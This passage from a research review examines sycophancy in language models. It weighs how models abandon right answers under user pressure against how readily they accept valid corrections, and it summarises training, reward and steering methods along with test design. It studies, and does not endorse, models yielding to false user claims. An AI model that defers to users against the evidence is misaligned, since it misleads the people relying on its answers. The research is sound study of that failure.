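Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also looked at how a trained model decided when to switch answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted its decision 96 percent of the time. The model had learned to pick whichever answer it rated more plausible. That works if it rates the right answer higher once someone proposes it, but not if it rates a wrong answer higher. A model that gives 106,252 a probability of 0.90 and the correct sum, 96,252, a probability of 0.08 will keep the wrong sum.

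### Less agreement, fewer corrections

In October 2026, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argued in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is mostly a side effect of a useful ability to revise answers in light of new information, rather than an attempt to please the user. They gave the model multiple-choice questions, each with a claim about the answer attributed to the user or to a source such as an expert, a textbook or a tool. The claim was correct for the half of the questions that the model had got wrong, and false for the half it had got right.

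| | Followed the user | Followed a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Neither Opus 5 nor Sonnet 5 comes close to yielding only when the critic is right. Opus 5 would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected most of what credible sources told it. The percentages combine cases where the source was right with cases where it was wrong, so they only set limits on how often each model accepted correct or false answers. If the two kinds of cases count equally, Opus 5 accepted at most 54 percent of the credible sources' correct answers, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96 percent of their false ones.

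Shapira and colleagues wouldn't necessarily blame Sonnet 5 for those false answers. They judge a revision by the support available at the time, and a claim from a normally reliable textbook is good support even when it turns out to be false. A count of harms still includes such a revision as a failure. If a trainer bases the reward on the answer key, the model is penalized for trusting a source it had good reason to trust.

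Differences between models could reflect each model's confidence in its first answer. To rule this out, the researchers changed one model at a time, either by instructing it to resist the user or by steering it, which alters its internal activations as it runs. The instructions mentioned only the user, yet the models also followed credible sources less. The drop in following users and the drop in following credible sources correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in two smaller open models.

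They then looked for a shared mechanism in the open models. They set to zero 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, whose removal should make sycophantic answers less likely. The models then gave way to users less often and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, including when their first answer was wrong. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the weights matched the first set. Two selections based on sycophancy alone shared 70 to 85 percent, so the overlap is large but far from complete.

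Training against sycophancy can also make models reject valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a user hesitantly suggest the correct answer. Models fine-tuned to disagree with false claims accepted only 27 to 47 percent of these corrections. Models without that training, prompted to reason step by step, accepted 61 to 75 percent. The paper gives no figure for models with neither the training nor the prompt, so the exact effect of the training is unknown.

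In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues trained models to answer a question that includes a user's opinion as they would without the opinion. This reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on questions without opinions. But they tested only wrong suggestions, and the method assumes that the opinion is irrelevant. If a trainer applied it to valid criticism of a wrong answer, the model would learn to repeat that answer, because the training target is the answer it gives without the criticism.

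### How tight is the connection?

In August 2026, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured resistance and updating in separate conversations. When a model's first answer was right, a user named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note that supported the correct one. These are averages over four datasets before any training:

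| | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a note |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% |

The models that resist pressure better also correct fewer errors, but the loss is small. Between the first row and the last, harm falls by 56 points and repair by only 10.

Some of the training runs caused a much larger loss of valid corrections. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset, it abandoned right answers 33 points less often but also corrected wrong ones 54 points less often. Across all models and datasets, this training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases and weakened updating in 9 of those 12. Those 9 include small losses, such as 3 points under one of two wordings of the note. Training only on updating sometimes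 had the reverse effect. On algebra problems, it made the same model correct errors 15 points more often but also abandon right answers 12 points more often.

Training on both kinds of example made models better at keeping right answers and at correcting wrong ones in 9 of the 16 cases. On a set of questions about obscure people and things, the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B abandoned fell by 47 points, and the share of wrong answers it corrected rose by at least 13 points. Qwen3-8B, which had been the most resistant to pressure before training, accounted for three of the seven failures. It got worse under pressure on three of the four datasets.

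This test also has a weakness. The notes always supported the correct answer and the pressure always supported a wrong one, so a model could get a perfect score by trusting anything labeled as a reference note and ignoring everything else. When Ma and colleagues presented the note's text as the user's own claim, all four models corrected fewer errors, so the label evidently had some influence.

Ma and colleagues also found that, of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behavior on one dataset, 32 to 45 were the same. The average changes in activation caused by pressure and by evidence also pointed in similar directions. Both measurements compared conversations with and without a second message, so some of the similarity may come from receiving any second message. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Lee found a similarity of 0.785 between the directions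 for giving up right answers and correcting wrong ones, but withdrew the result after randomly shuffled labels gave values between 0.6 and 0.9. The experiment with the 1,000 weights is better evidence because it changed the models and measured what happened.

### Room to check the answer

Lee's main result suggests that the connection is partly due to short replies. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions, and a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whether or not the answer was correct. The models could then write up to a fixed number of tokens before giving a final answer.

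| | Longest reply | Harm rate | Repair rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

When allowed longer replies, the model corrected far more errors, and on the science questions it abandoned no more right answers. Lee also trained a classifier on the model's activations to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. With short replies, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, which would be expected if both kinds of change depended on a general readiness to change. With long replies, the classifier did not improve on predictions made from the model's confidence alone.

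The challenge may not have caused the repairs. Lee read the first answer directly from the model's probabilities, before the model had written any reasoning, so the long reply was its first chance to work on the question. Asking it to think again, without objecting to its answer, might have repaired as many errors. But the result shows that a model can become much better at repair without a matching rise in harm.

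By the earlier formula for the change in accuracy, criticizing every answer helps only if the accuracy of the first answers, *a*, is below a limit set by the repair rate *c* and the harm rate *k*:

a < c/(c + k).

For Qwen3-4B on the science questions, the limit is 49.6/(49.6 + 3.6), or 93 percent, and the model started at 86 percent. OLMo-2-7B had a limit of 74 percent on such questions but started at 77 percent, so its estimated accuracy fell slightly. The more accurate a model is, the lower its harm rate must be for it to benefit from criticism that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

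### Rewarding the change

An ordinary reward for the final answer gives the same score to a corrected answer and one that was right all along. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the reward on whether the answer was right before and after the message. A wrong answer that becomes right earns 1, a right answer that stays right earns 0.6, a wrong answer that stays wrong earns −0.1, and a right answer that becomes wrong earns −1. During training, the model receives opposing, neutral or supportive messages at random, so it can't learn that every message means it should change its answer.

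The weights make the model more careful about switching. Suppose its first answer is right with probability *p*, and that changing a wrong answer repairs it with probability *c*. If a persistent error costs *b*, changing the answer has a higher expected reward than keeping it when

(1 − p) × c × (1 + b) > 1.6p.

With *c* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.1, the model should switch only if *p* is below 26 percent. A reward for the final answer alone would put the threshold at 33 percent. Raising *b* from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the threshold from 26 to 30 percent, so a heavier penalty for staying wrong encourages switching and puts more right answers at risk. In the experiments, a penalty of 0.1 produced more repairs than no penalty, while 0.4 raised harm as predicted. It also reduced repairs, which this calculation doesn't explain.

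The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over three sets of science questions. Repairs and harms are shares of all questions.

| | Repairs | Harms | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward for the change | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| The same, with more weight on the second reply | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
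| The same, with a second model choosing the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

The ordinary reward increased repairs and harms by about the same amount, while the new reward increased repairs and reduced harms. This is the clearest sign in these studies that training can increase repairs without also increasing harms. The last step raised accuracy further but more than doubled the harms, and about three quarters of the initially wrong answers stayed wrong.

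The messages in this experiment contained no information about the question. The model learned from them to ignore the critic's attitude and check its own work. It might still accept a detailed but false argument.

### Rewarding progress in the reasoning

Beigi and colleagues tried to improve a model's reasoning between a challenge and its answer. Their method, SMART, first collects many lines of reasoning with a tree search, which tries more alternatives where the model is unsure how to begin its next step. Each step earns a reward for reducing uncertainty about the answer, measured by entropy, and the complete solution earns another reward if it is right. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on both rewards.

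If a model gives two answers equal probability, the entropy is 1 bit. A step that raises one answer's probability to 80 percent lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits, for a reward of 0.28 before scaling. This reward is the same whether the favored answer is right or wrong, so the model depends on the reward at the end to learn to favor right answers.

| | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
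| Accuracy without a challenge | 55.6% | 51.9% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy after "Are you sure?", untrained | 12.4% | 18.3% | 13.2% |
| Accuracy after "Are you sure?", SMART | 51.6% | 50.2% | 59.6% |
| Valid corrections accepted, fine-tuned against sycophancy | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| Valid corrections accepted, SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

SMART nearly removed the damage from empty challenges, and the models still accepted most valid corrections. SMART also raised accuracy on questions in which the user asserted something false, so the models weren't simply following any user who named an answer.

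The method takes a lot of computation, since it needs a tree search for the training questions, and it requires access to the model's probabilities. Beigi and colleagues also report slight losses in programming, mathematics and general knowledge. More worryingly, LLaMA2-7B's accuracy was 38.9 percent when the challenge was reworded to "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect", compared with 51.6 percent for the usual wording, so some of what the model had learned was apparently tied to a phrase.

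### Steering the model as it reads

Developers can also try to separate pressure from evidence without retraining, but Lee's attempt shows that this is difficult. Adding a "keep your answer" direction to Qwen3-4B's activations cut harms from 6.1 percent to zero, but it also cut repairs from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. Lee then applied the direction only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. Although the classifier was fairly good, with a discrimination of 0.81, this raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee used the answer key instead.

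Ma and colleagues took the direction associated with yielding to pressure and the direction for updating on evidence, and subtracted from each the part that lies along the other. They called a setting selective if yielding didn't rise and updating improved under both wordings of the note. The subtraction increased the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. Even the best results were modest. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned right answers 9 points less often and corrected wrong ones 1.5 to 4.5 points more often, and Qwen3-8B barely changed. All of these results come from one multiple-choice dataset.

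He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, change how much attention a model pays to different parts of the message. The model first reads the input and quotes the words that express the user's opinion and the words that contain relevant information. When it then answers, their method, SPAE, reduces the attention on the opinion and increases it on the information. If words with a share *s* of the attention have their weight multiplied by *λ*, their new share is

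λs/(1 + (λ − 1)s).

Suppose the opinion and the information each start with 20 percent of the attention in one part of the model. Setting *λ* to 0.3 for the opinion reduces its share to 7 percent. SPAE then raises the information's share to 70 percent, which lowers the opinion's share to about 3 percent.

He et al. tested both sycophancy and stubbornness, meaning the failure to follow a supplied text that contradicts the model's answer. In a joint condition, the user and the text supported different answers. With SPAE, Qwen3.5-9B followed the text in 58 percent of these cases, up from 44, and the user in 5.5 percent, down from 22.5.

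This method requires a second call to the model and risks giving too little weight to users who are right. He and colleagues found that completely blocking attention to the user's opinion lowered accuracy from 97 to 93 percent when the user was correct, so they chose a milder setting that avoided this loss.

They also compared the methods in two-turn conversations, where the new material came after the model's first answer, and measured how much more often a model followed the text than the user. Ma and colleagues' subtraction improved this difference by 0 to 4.5 points across five models, a plain instruction to distinguish information from unsupported claims improved it by 13 to 32, and SPAE improved it by 21 to 48. Lee found no effect from telling a model not to change its answer without a reason, but Lee's challenges never contained reasons. An instruction seems to help when there is evidence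 to separate from opinion.

None of this shows that SPAE can repair persistent errors. He and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and the contradicting texts were deliberately false, so a model that followed them was obeying the supplied text rather than correcting an error. The method also treats a user's bare statement that an answer is wrong as pressure, even when the criticism is valid.

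### The missing measurement

A test of selectivity has to count both the errors a model fixes after criticism and the errors it introduces. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts only changes from right to wrong in its multi-turn test, since a change from wrong to right isn't clearly an error. That is reasonable for counting faults, but a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) measured how seven assistants responded to both correct and incorrect suggestions and found that willingness to update did not make a model selective.

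The test also has to separate the quality of a criticism from how impressive it looks. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, found that simple rebuttals produced the most repairs and rebuttals with citations the most harm. If a test paired valid criticism with confident experts and mistaken criticism with hesitant users, a model could pass it by listening to the confident ones. Here are made-up results for two models:

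| Criticism | Model that follows reasons | Model that follows confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, confident critic | 72% repaired | 80% repaired |
| Valid, hesitant critic | 70% repaired | 15% repaired |
| Mistaken, confident critic | 12% harmed | 80% harmed |
| Mistaken, hesitant critic | 10% harmed | 15% harmed |

In a test with only the first and last rows, the second model would do slightly better, with a repair rate 65 points above its harm rate, compared with 62 points for the first model. Over all four rows, the first model repairs 71 percent of its errors and harms 11 percent of its right answers, while the second model's rates are both 47.5 percent.

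An experimenter could build such a test from a model's own right and wrong answers to the same questions. Each answer would receive criticism with no reasons, sound reasons, or persuasive but faulty ones, and each version would come from both a confident and a hesitant critic. A critic's status can be evidence that the criticism is correct, so the test should vary it separately and tell the model how often such critics are right. The model should be free to reason at length before its first answer and after the criticism. A control group that gets only a request to reconsider would show how often, without criticism, the model corrects wrong answers and abandons right ones.

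The studies so far cover parts of this design. Shapira and colleagues varied the source of a claim but usually gave no argument for it, and Ma and colleagues supplied evidence that was always right. A model trained on a balanced set would have learned to yield to valid criticism if it repaired more errors when the reasons were sound and did little harm even when a mistaken critic was confident. If its repairs and harms both rose with the critic's confidence, it would only have learned to defer to confident critics.
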